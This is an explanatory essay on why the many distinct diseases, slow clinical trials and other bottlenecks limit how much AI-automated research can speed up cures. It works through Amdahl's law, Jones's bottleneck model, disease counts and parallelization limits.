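# How the variety of problems limits the speedup from automated research

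## What does it mean for the variety of problems to slow automated research?

Automated research is scientific work in which AI systems do much of the thinking, such as reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, writing software and analysing results. Its backers hope it will help people reach long-sought goals sooner, and curing disease is among those they mention most. How much sooner depends on more than how fast the AI thinks. Cells take time to grow, patients have to live with a treatment before anyone knows whether it helped, and regulators have to examine the results. A step that limits the pace of the whole process, however fast the other steps become, is called a bottleneck.

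One argument about bottlenecks is that automated research speeds up progress less when a goal consists of many different problems. *What Is Cancer?*, from the National Cancer Institute, counts more than 100 types of cancer, and a therapy that clears a leukemia may do nothing for a brain tumor. For each type, researchers must work out the biology and find possible drugs, and doctors must test those drugs in patients who have that type. If success against one type does little to shorten the work on the next, many experiments and trials would remain even if AI made the thinking nearly effortless.

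Problem heterogeneity is the degree to which a goal consists of distinct problems whose solutions do not carry over to the others. A speedup is the old time to reach a result divided by the new time, so a project that shrinks from eight years to four has a speedup of 2. The claim is that high heterogeneity keeps the speedup from automated research well below what one would expect from the speed of the machines.

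### How many problems, and what each one costs

The claim is about how many distinct problems there are and what each one requires. A problem can require time that nobody can shorten, or something scarce, such as volunteers with a rare tumor, laboratory animals, hours on an instrument, or money for a trial.

A list of disease names may overstate the number of separate problems, because certain mutations turn up in many types of cancer. The National Cancer Institute notes that doctors can use a few treatments for anyone whose cancer carries the targeted mutation, wherever in the body it started. The list may also understate the number, because each person's cancer has its own combination of genetic changes, it acquires more as it grows, and cells within one tumor can differ from each other. The number depends on how far each solution carries over to other cases, which researchers often learn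 only once they have the solution.

In work on protein structure, almost everything carried over from one protein to the next. Working out the shapes of a handful of proteins could take a PhD student most of their twenties, according to an August 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, and each protein looked like a separate project. In July 2021, the AI company DeepMind released structures predicted by its AlphaFold model for every protein in the human body. DeepMind had an unusually large and clean database to train on, and cancer researchers have no comparable database.

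Neither part of the claim would slow automated research on its own. Mathematics has a great many distinct problems, but many of them need no laboratory. In the degree–diameter problem, for example, mathematicians look for the largest network in which no point has more than a set number of links and no two points lie more than a set number of steps apart. Every pair of limits is a separate problem, and a public table tracks 126 of them. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, counted 192 new records in that table between January and 7 October 2026, spread over 80 of its entries. He cautions that the table's history is incomplete and that the count cannot show that AI caused the burst. Still, the number of problems did not prevent rapid progress on most of them, because a computer can both propose a network and check it exactly. Additional problems of this sort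 would require little besides more computing.

The opposite case is a slow test and only one problem. If all cancers were one disease with one cure, researchers would have to wait through a five-year trial only once. No amount of intelligence would remove that wait, but the variety of problems wouldn't be its cause.

Together, the two parts mean that the wait recurs for every disease, but the waits do not necessarily add up. A hundred five-year trials that begin on the same day all end five years later. The waits add up when trials compete for the same clinics, patients or funds, or when one trial must follow another because its design depends on the earlier results. In the second case, the time is called serial time, and extra workers cannot shorten it because the steps must happen in order. Much of the disagreement about how much variety slows research is about how much of the work has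 to wait for one of these reasons.

### What limits research when thinking is cheap

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, provides a useful vocabulary for these slowdowns. It borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. Amodei proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way: "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

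Amodei has in mind a system he calls powerful AI, which outperforms Nobel Prize winners across most fields, runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and can direct laboratory equipment or people through a computer. The last ability matters because biologists often object that AI can analyse their data but cannot produce more or better data. Amodei replies that they should picture a virtual biologist who decides which experiments to run and invents new ways of measuring, rather than a tool for data analysis.

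Even such a system would run into limits, and Amodei lists five:

- The speed of the outside world. Bacteria and other cells grow at their own pace, so an experiment that involves culturing them can take days or weeks no matter who designed it.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. A superior intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
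- Intrinsic complexity. The motion of three bodies under each other's gravity is chaotic, and in general even a very powerful AI could predict it only slightly further ahead than present computers can.
- Constraints from humans. The law requires clinical trials, and an AI that respects the law has to wait for them.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light.

These limits depend on the variety of diseases to different degrees. Waiting for cells and collecting missing data tend to recur with each new disease, while physical laws are the same however many diseases there are. Human constraints recur only in part, since a legislature can reform trial rules for all diseases at once, but a hospital has to recruit patients again for each trial. Complexity also recurs only in part, because many diseases involve the same complex metabolism, and understanding it better might help with several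 of them.

These limits can change over time. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of them, for instance through experiments in a dish that answer questions that used to require live animals. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, argues that evidence becomes the scarce resource once reasoning is abundant. He considers a related objection, that capable AI should also make it easier to choose experiments and check conclusions, since both are largely reasoning. He answers that a model cannot use a measurement that nobody has made. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which measurements a given cure requires, and a cleverer researcher might need fewer of them or find quicker ones.

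The Effective Altruism Forum post *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity* argues that nobody can rush animal and human trials, because a treatment's effects on the body may take years or decades to appear. A commenter proposes replacing them with vast numbers of experiments on tissue in miniature devices, or on genetically modified zebrafish, which can develop cancer in two to four weeks. The post's author doubts that such schemes connect to the reality of biomedical research. Neither offers a test. The substitutes would shorten the wait only to the extent that results in fish and tissue predict results in patients. How well they do is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between diseases.

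### From target to approval

In medicine, most of the work on each problem is taking a drug from an idea to a pharmacy. Researchers begin with a target, which is a gene, protein, biological pathway or other part of the disease process that a therapy might act on to help the patient. The choice starts as an educated guess, according to *Understand The R&D Process*, a guide from NCATS, a center of the US National Institutes of Health. Researchers then check in cells and living organisms whether acting on the target has the effect they hoped for. Next they look for a candidate, a specific substance that acts on the target. They may screen large libraries of compounds, design a molecule or try an existing drug, and they compare the best finds for toxicity, how the body absorbs and breaks them down, and ease of manufacture. Preclinical research follows, which *The Drug Development Process*, from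 the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes as laboratory and animal testing to answer basic questions about safety. Trials in people then come in stages, set out in the FDA's *Step 3*. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small group to learn what dose the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. In Phase 2, they give it to a larger group of patients with the disease to look for first signs of benefit and further side effects. Phase 3 is larger and longer still, to establish whether the drug benefits a specific population and to catch rare or slow harms. Finally, the developer submits all the evidence to the regulator. As the FDA's *Step 4* explains, reviewers examine the data, inspectors visit trial sites, and a senior official decides whether to approve the drug for sale.

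Different diseases require separate work at several points along this path. The developer has to show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use in the population studied, so proving that it works against one cancer does not by itself prove that it works against another. The work can become specific to one disease as early as Phase 1. Researchers often start with healthy volunteers, but they run Phase 1 of a cancer drug in patients with the type of cancer they mean to treat. Some things do carry over from one disease to another, such as screening robots, methods for predicting toxicity and manufacturing experience.

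Most of the thinking happens early, in choosing the target and designing the candidate, and some goes into planning the trials and interpreting their results. The trials themselves consist largely of giving people a drug and watching what happens. NCATS notes that researchers often have to go back and find a new target or a new candidate, so a single disease may require going through at least part of the process several times.

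### Three things a speedup can refer to

People who argue about how much AI will accelerate medicine are often measuring different things. They may mean the time to finish one project, such as a drug for one disease. They may mean the rate at which problems are solved, such as the number of new cures per year. Or they may mean the time until every problem on a list is solved, which is what "curing cancer" literally means.

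These three measures can differ widely. Suppose there are 100 diseases, each needing four years of thinking and then four years of trials, and every drug works. Suppose also that the clinics can run ten trials at a time, and that scientists prepare later drugs while earlier ones are in trials, so the clinics are always full once the first drugs are ready. Curing all 100 diseases then takes 44 years. If AI reduces the thinking time to nothing, a single project takes four years instead of eight, a speedup of 2. Once trials are running, the rate stays at ten cures every four years, because the clinics were already full. Curing all 100 diseases takes 40 years instead of 44, a speedup of only 1.1.

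The results depend heavily on the assumptions. With twice as many clinics, the AI-assisted program would finish the list in 20 years, although each project would still take four years. If half the original clinics had been idle for lack of scientists, AI assistance alone would have doubled the rate of progress. Real diseases also differ in difficulty, so the list could remain unfinished long after most patients had a cure.

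Reported figures for AI in the laboratory need the same care. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) describe an automated chemistry platform that ran 688 experiments in eight days. A chemist working by hand would need about half a day for each, so they count this as a speedup of around 40. But the platform handled sixteen samples at once, and they point out that such systems gain mainly from working in parallel and without breaks, and less from doing each task faster. Running 40 times as many experiments per week is valuable to someone with hundreds of compounds to test, but much less so to someone waiting on one slow result.

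Public claims also switch between the three meanings. The same review cites a company that reported going from discovery to a preclinical candidate for a lung disease in 18 months instead of at least five or six years, which is a speedup of one part of one project. Amodei's prediction of at least ten times as many major biological discoveries is about a rate. He does not conclude from this that the list will be finished, and he allows that some rare and difficult cancers may persist.

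Some people think the variety of problems will slow automated research a lot. Ruxandra Teslo (2026) argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a better drug does not make its own trial run faster. Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* that the German politician Karl Lauterbach, together with doctors, called a cure for cancer within a decade impossible. Amodei thinks the slowdown will be much smaller. He expects many major discoveries to proceed in parallel, which is part of why he forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he adds that drugs with larger effects can be tested in smaller trials.

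## How much faster does one project go when only the thinking speeds up?

Suppose a drug project takes ten years, with researchers thinking for three and running experiments and trials for seven. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous and changes nothing else, the project still takes seven years, so the speedup is 10/7, or about 1.4. These durations are only an illustration, but the same calculation works for any others.

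### Amdahl's law

The general rule comes from computing. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only those parts of a program that several processors can share, while the rest takes as long as before. The same reasoning applies to a research project. Let its original duration be 1, let f be the fraction of that time that AI speeds up, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds it up. That part now takes f/s, and everything else still takes 1 − f. Dividing the old time by the new time gives Amdahl's law:

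speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches its upper limit of 1/(1 − f). In the ten-year project, f is 0.3, so the limit is 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold speedup in thinking. If thinking becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 7.3 years, and if it becomes a hundred times as fast, 7.03 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would save less than four months beyond the tenfold case. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives a similar example from chip design. If engineers spend a fifth of their time writing a design and AI does the writing 20 times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1.235. Infinitely fast writing would raise that only to 1.25.

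A project can therefore go ten times faster only if thinking took up at least 90% of the original time. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy suggests that the share might be close to 90% in pure mathematics. He suggests perhaps 30% for commercial aviation, because people still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, convince regulators and replace existing fleets. Those shares would limit the speedup to about 10 for mathematics and 1.4 for aviation. He offers the percentages for the sake of argument, not as measurements.

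The law describes steps that follow one another, but *Between Spark and Silicon* warns that real work rarely happens in such a strict sequence. Scientists often plan the next study while the current one is running. If one of the three years of thinking overlaps with the experiments, the project takes nine years instead of ten before any speedup. Instantaneous thinking still leaves seven years, so the speedup falls to about 1.3.

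Amdahl's law also assumes that the size of the project is fixed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to people working with AI, contrasts it with a 1988 argument by Gustafson, who asked how much more work gets done in the same time rather than how much sooner a given job ends. A laboratory with nearly unlimited capacity for thinking might start many more projects without finishing any one of them sooner.

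When parts of a project speed up by different amounts, the project's overall speedup is 1/(w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …), where each w is one part's share of the original time and each s is that part's speedup. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) identifies this as a weighted harmonic mean of the speedups, an average in which the smallest numbers count most.

### Estimates for biomedical research

To use the formula, we need to know how a project's time is divided and how much each part can speed up. Hebenstreit and colleagues tried to estimate both. They split a biomedical project into nine tasks: reviewing what is known, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethical approval and permits, running the experiments, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing the paper, and getting it published. They class running the experiments as physical and the other eight as cognitive.

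They then searched the literature up to March 2025 for reported speedups, and found 20 figures in 16 publications. Many of the figures are below 3, others are above 10 for physical tasks or above 50 for cognitive ones, and few fall in between. One of the lower figures comes from a robotic chemistry system that made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. In one of the higher cases, AI took five minutes to do an analysis of gene activity that specialist facilities reported needing 10 to 12 hours to do.

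Hebenstreit and colleagues chose their inputs from these two clusters. They took 2 as the speedup AI could deliver at the time for both cognitive and physical tasks. They assumed that much more capable future systems would deliver speedups of 100 for cognitive tasks and 25 for physical ones. The lower figure describes systems that are now well out of date, because AI has advanced a great deal since March 2025.

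The high figures mostly come from single tasks under favourable conditions. One protein-engineering project shows how much the conditions matter. With an automated laboratory it took six months, including shipping delays, a speedup of at most 2 over the usual six to twelve months. Its developers thought the same system could finish in one or two weeks if it ran continuously, which might make the speedup 15 to 50.

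Hebenstreit and colleagues apply the factors to a hypothetical 36-month project, about the length of a PhD. Thinking takes 24 months and laboratory work takes 12, including three months of biological waiting time that no technology can shorten. They divide the rest by the speedup and then add the three months back. If both kinds of task go twice as fast, the project takes 19.5 months, a speedup of 1.8. If thinking goes a hundred times as fast and nothing else changes, it takes about 12 months, a speedup of 3. With the highest factors for both, it takes 3.6 months, including the three months of waiting, a speedup of 10.

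The tenfold figure therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that only three of the twelve laboratory months are spent waiting. If nine were, the same factors would give a speedup of less than 4. The imagined project also ends with a published paper rather than a treatment. Suppose the seven years of experiments and trials in the ten-year drug project consist of two years of laboratory work and five years of waiting for results in patients. If thinking went a hundred times as fast and laboratory work 25 times as fast, the project would still take 5.11 years, a speedup of just under 2.

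Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight senior researchers, each of whom had led or coordinated a study in a leading journal. Their projects took 72 months on average, with about 73% of that time spent on tasks classed as cognitive. If those tasks took no time, the projects would go about 3.6 times as fast, a much larger speedup than in the drug example. But the cognitive tasks include a lot of waiting for other people. Publication was among the most time-consuming tasks in the survey. In one study that the review cites, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on it per round. AI could produce a review in minutes, but authors would save the 17 weeks only if journals agreed to rely on it.

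Most of the eight researchers doubted the highest speedup factors for the core scientific work. All seven who answered the question thought a hundredfold speedup of experimental design was an overestimate. Seven of eight thought the same about forming hypotheses, and seven of eight thought the 25-fold figure for running experiments was too high. They found large speedups more believable for paperwork. Four of seven called the figure for ethical approval plausible, and four of eight said the same about the figure for writing papers. All eight considered the scientific community's capacity to absorb the change at least a moderate limit.

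Eight people are too few to represent biomedical research. Before they answered, they had also seen a table of published speedups, which might have raised their estimates. Most still found the factors for scientific work too high, though their experience of running past projects may be a poor guide to AI that none of them had worked with. Their point about measurement is harder to dismiss. One wrote that "the blood sampling of 200 individuals simply takes a definite time", which would be true whoever planned the study.

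### When a laboratory can move its money

So far each step has had a fixed place in the schedule, but in practice a laboratory that saves money on one task can spend it on another. The economist Benjamin F. Jones models this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a range of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, including microscopes and centrifuges as well as computers. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to progress as fast as possible. The results are multiples of the rate of progress per dollar, not speedups of a single project.

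The speedup depends on three quantities: the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how much weak performance at one task holds back the whole project. Jones calls the last one θ (theta). To combine the tasks, he raises the output of each to the power θ, takes the average, and raises the result to the power 1/θ. Different values of θ give different kinds of average.

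Suppose two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1, so every kind of average is also 1. The table shows what happens when one task improves enormously and the other stays the same.

| θ | Kind of average | One task improves to 100 | One task becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50.5 | Infinite |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 10 | Infinite |
| −0.2 | Between geometric and harmonic | 6 | 32 |
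| −0.5 | Between geometric and harmonic | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.98 | 2 |
| −∞ | The smaller number | 1 | 1 |

With an arithmetic mean, excellent work on one task makes up for mediocre work on the other, just as a student can miss one exam question and still do well. With a harmonic mean, the weaker task limits the whole. Jones summed this up in an April 2026 talk (*Benjamin F. Jones*, San Francisco Fed, 2026) as "Bottlenecks kill infinities." He gives the example of a rocket without an engine, which will not fly however good its other thousand parts are.

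Jones thinks θ is around −1 in a typical field. In US and OECD statistics, pay makes up roughly two thirds of research spending, so he assumes the remaining third goes to machines. If machines then became infinitely productive at everything they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast.

You can check that number by hand. The machine tasks accounted for a third of what was holding the average down. Removing them raises the average by a factor of 1/(2/3), or 1.5, the same speedup Amdahl's law gives when a third of the time disappears. The laboratory also shifts the third of its budget it had spent on machines to people, who then get 1.5 times as much done. Multiplying the two factors gives 2.25.

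The extra factor of 1.5 depends on whether spending more on the remaining tasks produces more progress. A laboratory can often achieve this by hiring people to run more tests, but a sponsor who spends twice as much on a five-year trial still has to wait five years. For a single project whose remaining steps are mostly waiting, the gain from reallocating money would be small, so an estimate closer to Amdahl's 1.5 seems better than 2.25.

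AI can also take over tasks that people do now, and this makes a much larger difference. The table shows how many times faster progress could be, at most, in several cases if AI were infinitely productive. The values 2.25, 4, 225 and 1.44 are Jones's own results, and the others follow from his formula.

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | All machine tasks infinitely productive, θ = −1 | Half of machine spending unaffected, θ = −1 | All machine tasks infinitely productive, θ = −0.5 |
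|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 | 8 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 | 27 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 | 3,375 |

Jones's maximum speedup of 225 requires every machine in the laboratory to become infinitely productive, but better reasoning does not make a centrifuge spin faster or a building cheaper. If only half of machine spending goes to tasks that AI can do, the maximum drops to about 18. That is still a very large speedup, and it depends on AI taking over nine tenths of what human researchers do.

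Jones uses a tenfold increase in the rate of progress as his threshold for transformative AI, because the industrial revolution raised economic growth by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. With θ at −1, AI has to take over about half of all human research tasks before a tenfold increase is possible. Beyond that point, the machine productivity needed to reach the threshold falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks. It has to rise about a hundredfold if AI does 60% of the human tasks, but only tenfold if AI does 80%. Jones applies this to Amodei's powerful AI, with its millions of fast copies, and concludes that it would fall short of a tenfold increase if more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer.

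These multiples describe the initial jump. In many areas, discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easier ones, and there the later effect of AI would be smaller. Jones also notes that accelerations far below tenfold would matter a great deal. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

### How good is the evidence for θ?

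The ceiling in the last column of the table depends heavily on θ. Moving θ from −1 to −0.5 doubles the ceiling when AI takes over a quarter of human tasks, and raises it fifteenfold when AI takes over 90%. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through the same kind of formula for AI research, using a value of −0.2. With that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress in AI software about 30 times. The article also quotes the research group Epoch, which knew of "no good estimate of this key parameter" for AI research.

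Jones's main evidence is a study that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor published in 2019. They looked at how different people's contributions combine in science and invention, and estimated θ separately for hundreds of fields. θ was negative in every field, with a median of about −1.

That result is broad, but the study varied people, not machines. It supports the idea that one weak contribution pulls down joint work, without showing whether a slow animal study would hold back a brilliant AI to the same degree. Jones acknowledges this difference in a footnote and answers that the same analytic principles apply. They may, but the same method could still give a different number for each case. Finding out would require a study that varies the machines. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) took a step in this direction for AI research by assembling data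 on computing and research staff at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. For other fields, Jones proposes experiments in which researchers would vary the effort on each task and see how the result changes.

Jones also argues, more informally, that if θ were high, vast improvements in one important task should already have made progress explode. He says in the talk that computing per dollar has improved by a factor of about 10 to the power 17 in five decades, while productivity in the economy has roughly tripled. Analysing data is a large part of economists' work, and they can now run in seconds a statistical analysis that would take a lifetime by hand. Yet, as far as he can tell, economics has not advanced anywhere near ten times faster since. He makes much the same point about microscopes, which are central to biology, though many diseases still lack good treatments.

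This argument makes a high θ look unlikely, but it is less useful for distinguishing a θ of −1 from one of −0.5. Jones admits that there is no agreed way to measure progress in economics. A field can also slow down because its remaining problems are harder, which would hide some of the benefit of better tools. Strong bottlenecks seem common in research, but the exact ceilings are uncertain, especially the very high ones.

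### Would a better thinker need fewer experiments?

All these calculations assume a fixed list of tasks. AI does some of them faster or in place of people, but no task is dropped. Applying Amdahl's law here assumes that AI is a faster version of the same researcher and would choose the same experiments, but a better researcher might choose fewer or different ones.

Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left two changes out of their estimates: replacing experiments on cells or animals with computer simulations, and using AI to decide which experiments are worth doing. They found these changes too hard to quantify, and they say that leaving them out makes the estimated gains smaller but better supported. Duraisamy allows that the proportions in his examples could shift once AI becomes capable enough. Even in computing, *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues that a fixed division of the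 work no longer describes modern machines, which combine many kinds of specialised hardware.

Let g be the fraction of the ten-year project's seven years of experiments and trials that better reasoning makes unnecessary. With instantaneous thinking, the project takes 7 × (1 − g) years. If g is a quarter, that is 5.25 years and a speedup of 1.9. If g is a half, it is 3.5 years and a speedup of 2.9. Avoiding a single four-month study would save more time than going from tenfold faster thinking to instantaneous thinking. So the quality of the reasoning may matter much more than its speed, which is the most important thing the simple calculation leaves out.

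Better reasoning could save experimental time by showing from existing data that an idea will fail, so that no one has to run the study. How often this could prevent a drug from failing is a large question of its own. Better reasoning could also replace measurements with predictions, as AlphaFold did for many protein structures, but Duraisamy estimates that AlphaFold's training data probably took 100,000 years of work by PhD students. In fields without such data, people may have to run many experiments before AI can make any unnecessary.

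Planning ahead could also save time. Suppose a researcher needs three rounds of experiments, each lasting three months and each with two possible outcomes that determine the next step. Done in order, this takes nine months and three experiments. If AI can work out every branch beforehand, a laboratory could run all seven possible experiments at once and finish in three months. But the number of experiments roughly doubles with each added round, so 20 rounds would take more than a million. Extra laboratory capacity can therefore save a few rounds of waiting, but not many, unless the AI can also guess most of the outcomes correctly.

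Jones's model already covers part of the objection. When a simulation replaces an experiment that people used to run, the model counts this as automation because a machine has taken over a human task. But the model can't represent a task that disappears altogether. It also holds human researchers' productivity constant, so it leaves out the gain when AI advice helps a person run a better experiment.

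Jones mentions that new tools may also create new work for people. He cites the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computers transformed the calculations but people still do a large share of the important tasks. In his talk, he also describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists had known. Somebody has to make and test a material before anyone can use it, so a large number of good suggestions can leave a laboratory with more experiments than it can run.

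AI may not be equally good at choosing experiments and proposing things to test. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) describes AI as a better way of searching through enormous numbers of combinations. It finds AI strong at design, with AlphaFold as its example, and describes AI's help with generating research questions as subtler. Better designs can reduce the number of candidates that need testing before one works. Choosing a decisive experiment is a different skill, and the time it could save is harder to estimate.

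Even excellent reasoning would do little to shorten some delays. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, argues that most research programs are limited by physical, institutional and human bottlenecks, such as the 12 to 18 months it takes to get a grant, rather than by searching the literature, generating hypotheses or analysing data. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that fields will speed up by different amounts depending on how well they remove the bottlenecks in checking results, and that AI could help remove some of them. When a listener asked Jones whether AI might do this better than earlier technologies had, he said yes, but expected the largest effects where the whole job takes place on a computer. Cancer research, he said, still requires a great deal of laboratory work.

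Assuming a fixed list of tasks therefore seems wrong for the early part of a drug project but more reasonable for the later part. Researchers largely choose which laboratory experiments to run, so better judgement can reduce the number. They have much less freedom once they need evidence from patients, because regulators have to accept it and some effects take years to appear. Suppose again that the ten-year project contains two years of laboratory work and five years of trials. If AI made all the thinking instantaneous and all the laboratory experiments unnecessary, the project would still take five years. That is a speedup of 2, only slightly more than the speedup from robots and fast thinking with the full list of tasks. A speedup of 10 would also require cutting the trials from five years to one.

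## What changes when the goal contains hundreds of separate problems?

The estimates so far each cover a single project. Curing disease would take many projects, and some would speed up much more than others. The rate of new cures could therefore rise a lot while the date of the last cure hardly changes. The gap between these two effects depends on how many separate problems there are and how much the work on one slows work on the others.

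### How many diseases are there?

Nobody has a definitive count of the types of cancer. The National Cancer Institute's figure of more than 100 is at the low end, and Transformer puts the number at over 200. Doctors often divide the types further by molecular features. They treat a breast cancer whose cells carry hormone receptors differently from one with large amounts of a protein called HER2, so anyone planning trials has to count breast cancer as several diseases.

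Even a single tumor can pose more than one problem, because its cells differ. The patient needs a second drug if the first kills most of the cells but spares a few resistant ones. If every resistant group of cells counts as a separate problem, the number of problems has no obvious upper limit.

Rare diseases are easier to count, but the totals still vary. In the United States, a disease is rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people, and in the European Union if it affects fewer than 1 in 2,000. People usually cite a total of about 7,000 diseases. In *How many rare diseases are there?*, Haendel, Vasilevsky and colleagues (2020) merged the main databases and counted only the most specific entries. For example, they included tetralogy of Fallot, a specific heart malformation, but not the broader category of congenital heart disease. They counted 10,393 diseases, of which 6,370 appeared in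 at least three databases and 4,023 in only one, and they warn that the total needs much more rigorous checking.

Other counts are below and above that figure. *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) counted 6,172 rare diseases in the European database Orphanet. *List of Rare Diseases Tops 10,000* (Miller, 2022) reported that the organisation RARE-X had counted 10,867, or 11,792 with subtypes and parent disorders included.

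Much of the disagreement is about what to count as one disease. According to Mondo, a project that combines disease databases, Orphanet counts only what it considers distinct disorders, while two American lists also count subtypes. A shared gene doesn't settle the question either. Different mutations in the gene PIK3CA can cause several malformation syndromes and several cancers. Haendel and colleagues argue that these are separate diseases because they look different in patients and need different treatment.

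The share of rare diseases that already have a treatment depends just as much on which list of diseases is used. Since 1983, the US government has offered financial incentives for developing drugs for rare diseases, known as "orphan" drugs. *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions* (Fermaglich and Miller, 2023) reviewed 40 years of the program's records. Companies had obtained orphan status for drugs against 1,079 rare diseases, and approval for at least one such drug in 392 of them. Those 392 diseases are about 6% of Orphanet's list, or 4% of the list that Haendel and colleagues compiled. *Recommendations for the use of clinical outcome assessments* puts the share below 5%.

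The answer is very different for China's official list of rare diseases, which has only 207 entries. According to *The impact of China's drug regulatory reform on access to orphan drugs*, 115 of them (56%) had a drug approved in the United States by the end of 2025. A short official list probably favours diseases that doctors know well, including many they can already treat.

The American count of 392 also leaves out drugs that reached the market without orphan status, and there may be many of them. *Quantifying hope* found that by 2021 the European regulator had approved treatments with orphan status for 113 rare conditions and treatments without it for 201. But an approved drug may only ease symptoms, so the share of rare diseases with a cure must be lower than the share with a treatment.

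Nguengang Wakap and colleagues found that 149 rare diseases, about 4% of those they analysed, accounted for roughly 80% of all rare-disease patients. About 85% of the diseases affected fewer than one person in a million. Researchers could therefore help most patients while nearly all the diseases remained unsolved.

### Two hundred problems at once

Even when most of the problems in a goal are solved quickly, the last one can take much longer. As a simple model, suppose a goal consists of 200 independent problems, each with its own team from the start. The time to solve each problem follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10 years, so a team that is still working has the same chance of success each month, however long it has been trying. Many teams then succeed within a few years, but a few need several decades.

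While all 200 problems are open, the next solution arrives after 10/200 of a year on average, or about 18 days. When only two are left, the wait is five years, and the final problem takes another ten. The average time to finish everything is the sum of these waits:

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200) ≈ 59 years

Now suppose AI makes work on 160 of the problems ten times as fast and does nothing for the other 40. The rate at which the teams initially solve problems rises from 200/10 = 20 a year to 160/1 + 40/10 = 164 a year, about 8 times as many. But the 40 slow problems still take 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/40) years to finish, or about 43, so the speedup for the whole list is only 1.4.

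| Years from the start | Average number solved without AI | Average number solved with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 105 |
| 5 | 79 | 175 |
| 10 | 126 | 185 |
| 20 | 173 | 195 |
| 40 | 196 | 199 |

Both figures are correct, because the fast problems supply nearly all the early solutions while the slow ones determine when the list is complete. After about two and a half years, the teams with AI solve fewer problems per year than they would have without it, because they have already solved most of the easy ones. Finishing the list takes four decades longer than the two years someone might predict after seeing 105 solutions in the first year.

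Even one problem that lags behind the rest can greatly delay finishing the whole list. If AI sped up work on all 200 problems tenfold, the list would take about 6 years. If it sped up 199 of them tenfold and left one unchanged, the list would take about 11.5 years on average, nearly twice as long.

The total time is much less sensitive to the number of problems. Going from 200 problems to 400 adds only about 7 years to the original 59, because teams work on the extra problems in parallel with the others. By the same formula, curing 11,792 rare diseases would take only 6 or 7 years longer than curing 6,172, as long as each disease had its own team. But if one team had to solve the problems one by one, 200 would take 2,000 years and 400 would take 4,000. So a large number of problems is a serious obstacle only if people can't work on them at the same time.

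The exponential distribution is convenient but unrealistic for medicine, because it allows a team to cure a disease in its first week. If every problem also needed five years of trials at the end, there would be no cures for the first five years, with or without AI, and the last cure would arrive after 64 years without AI and 48 years with it. The model also treats the 200 problems as equally hard to begin with. If a few diseases are far harder than the rest and AI helps least with those, the last cures would take even longer.

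### How many researchers can work at once?

Giving every problem its own team takes a lot of researchers, and AI could supply them. Many economic models assume that more researchers always help, though with diminishing returns. In these models, the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power, λ (lambda). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 3/4, so ten times as many researchers make progress about 5.6 times as fast. The formula has no ceiling, so a millionfold increase would make progress more than 30,000 times as fast.

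Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. They cannot double its output within ten minutes, however many of them join the team, because they have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. With today's tools, those rounds have to happen one after another.

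Trammell therefore adds a limit to the usual models. Research effort counts only up to the amount that people can divide into useful tasks, coordinate and recombine. He calls the methods for this "parallelization technology", and one of his examples is software that lets many AI agents work as a team. If the available methods can coordinate only 1,000 AI researchers on a problem, adding another 999,000 achieves nothing until the methods improve.

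Since parallelization technology can itself improve, the outcome depends on how quickly it does so. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- It improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows. The limit then never matters, and the usual models give the right answer.
- It improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than technology in general. Progress still accelerates explosively, but the explosion is slower.
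- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automating research may then raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

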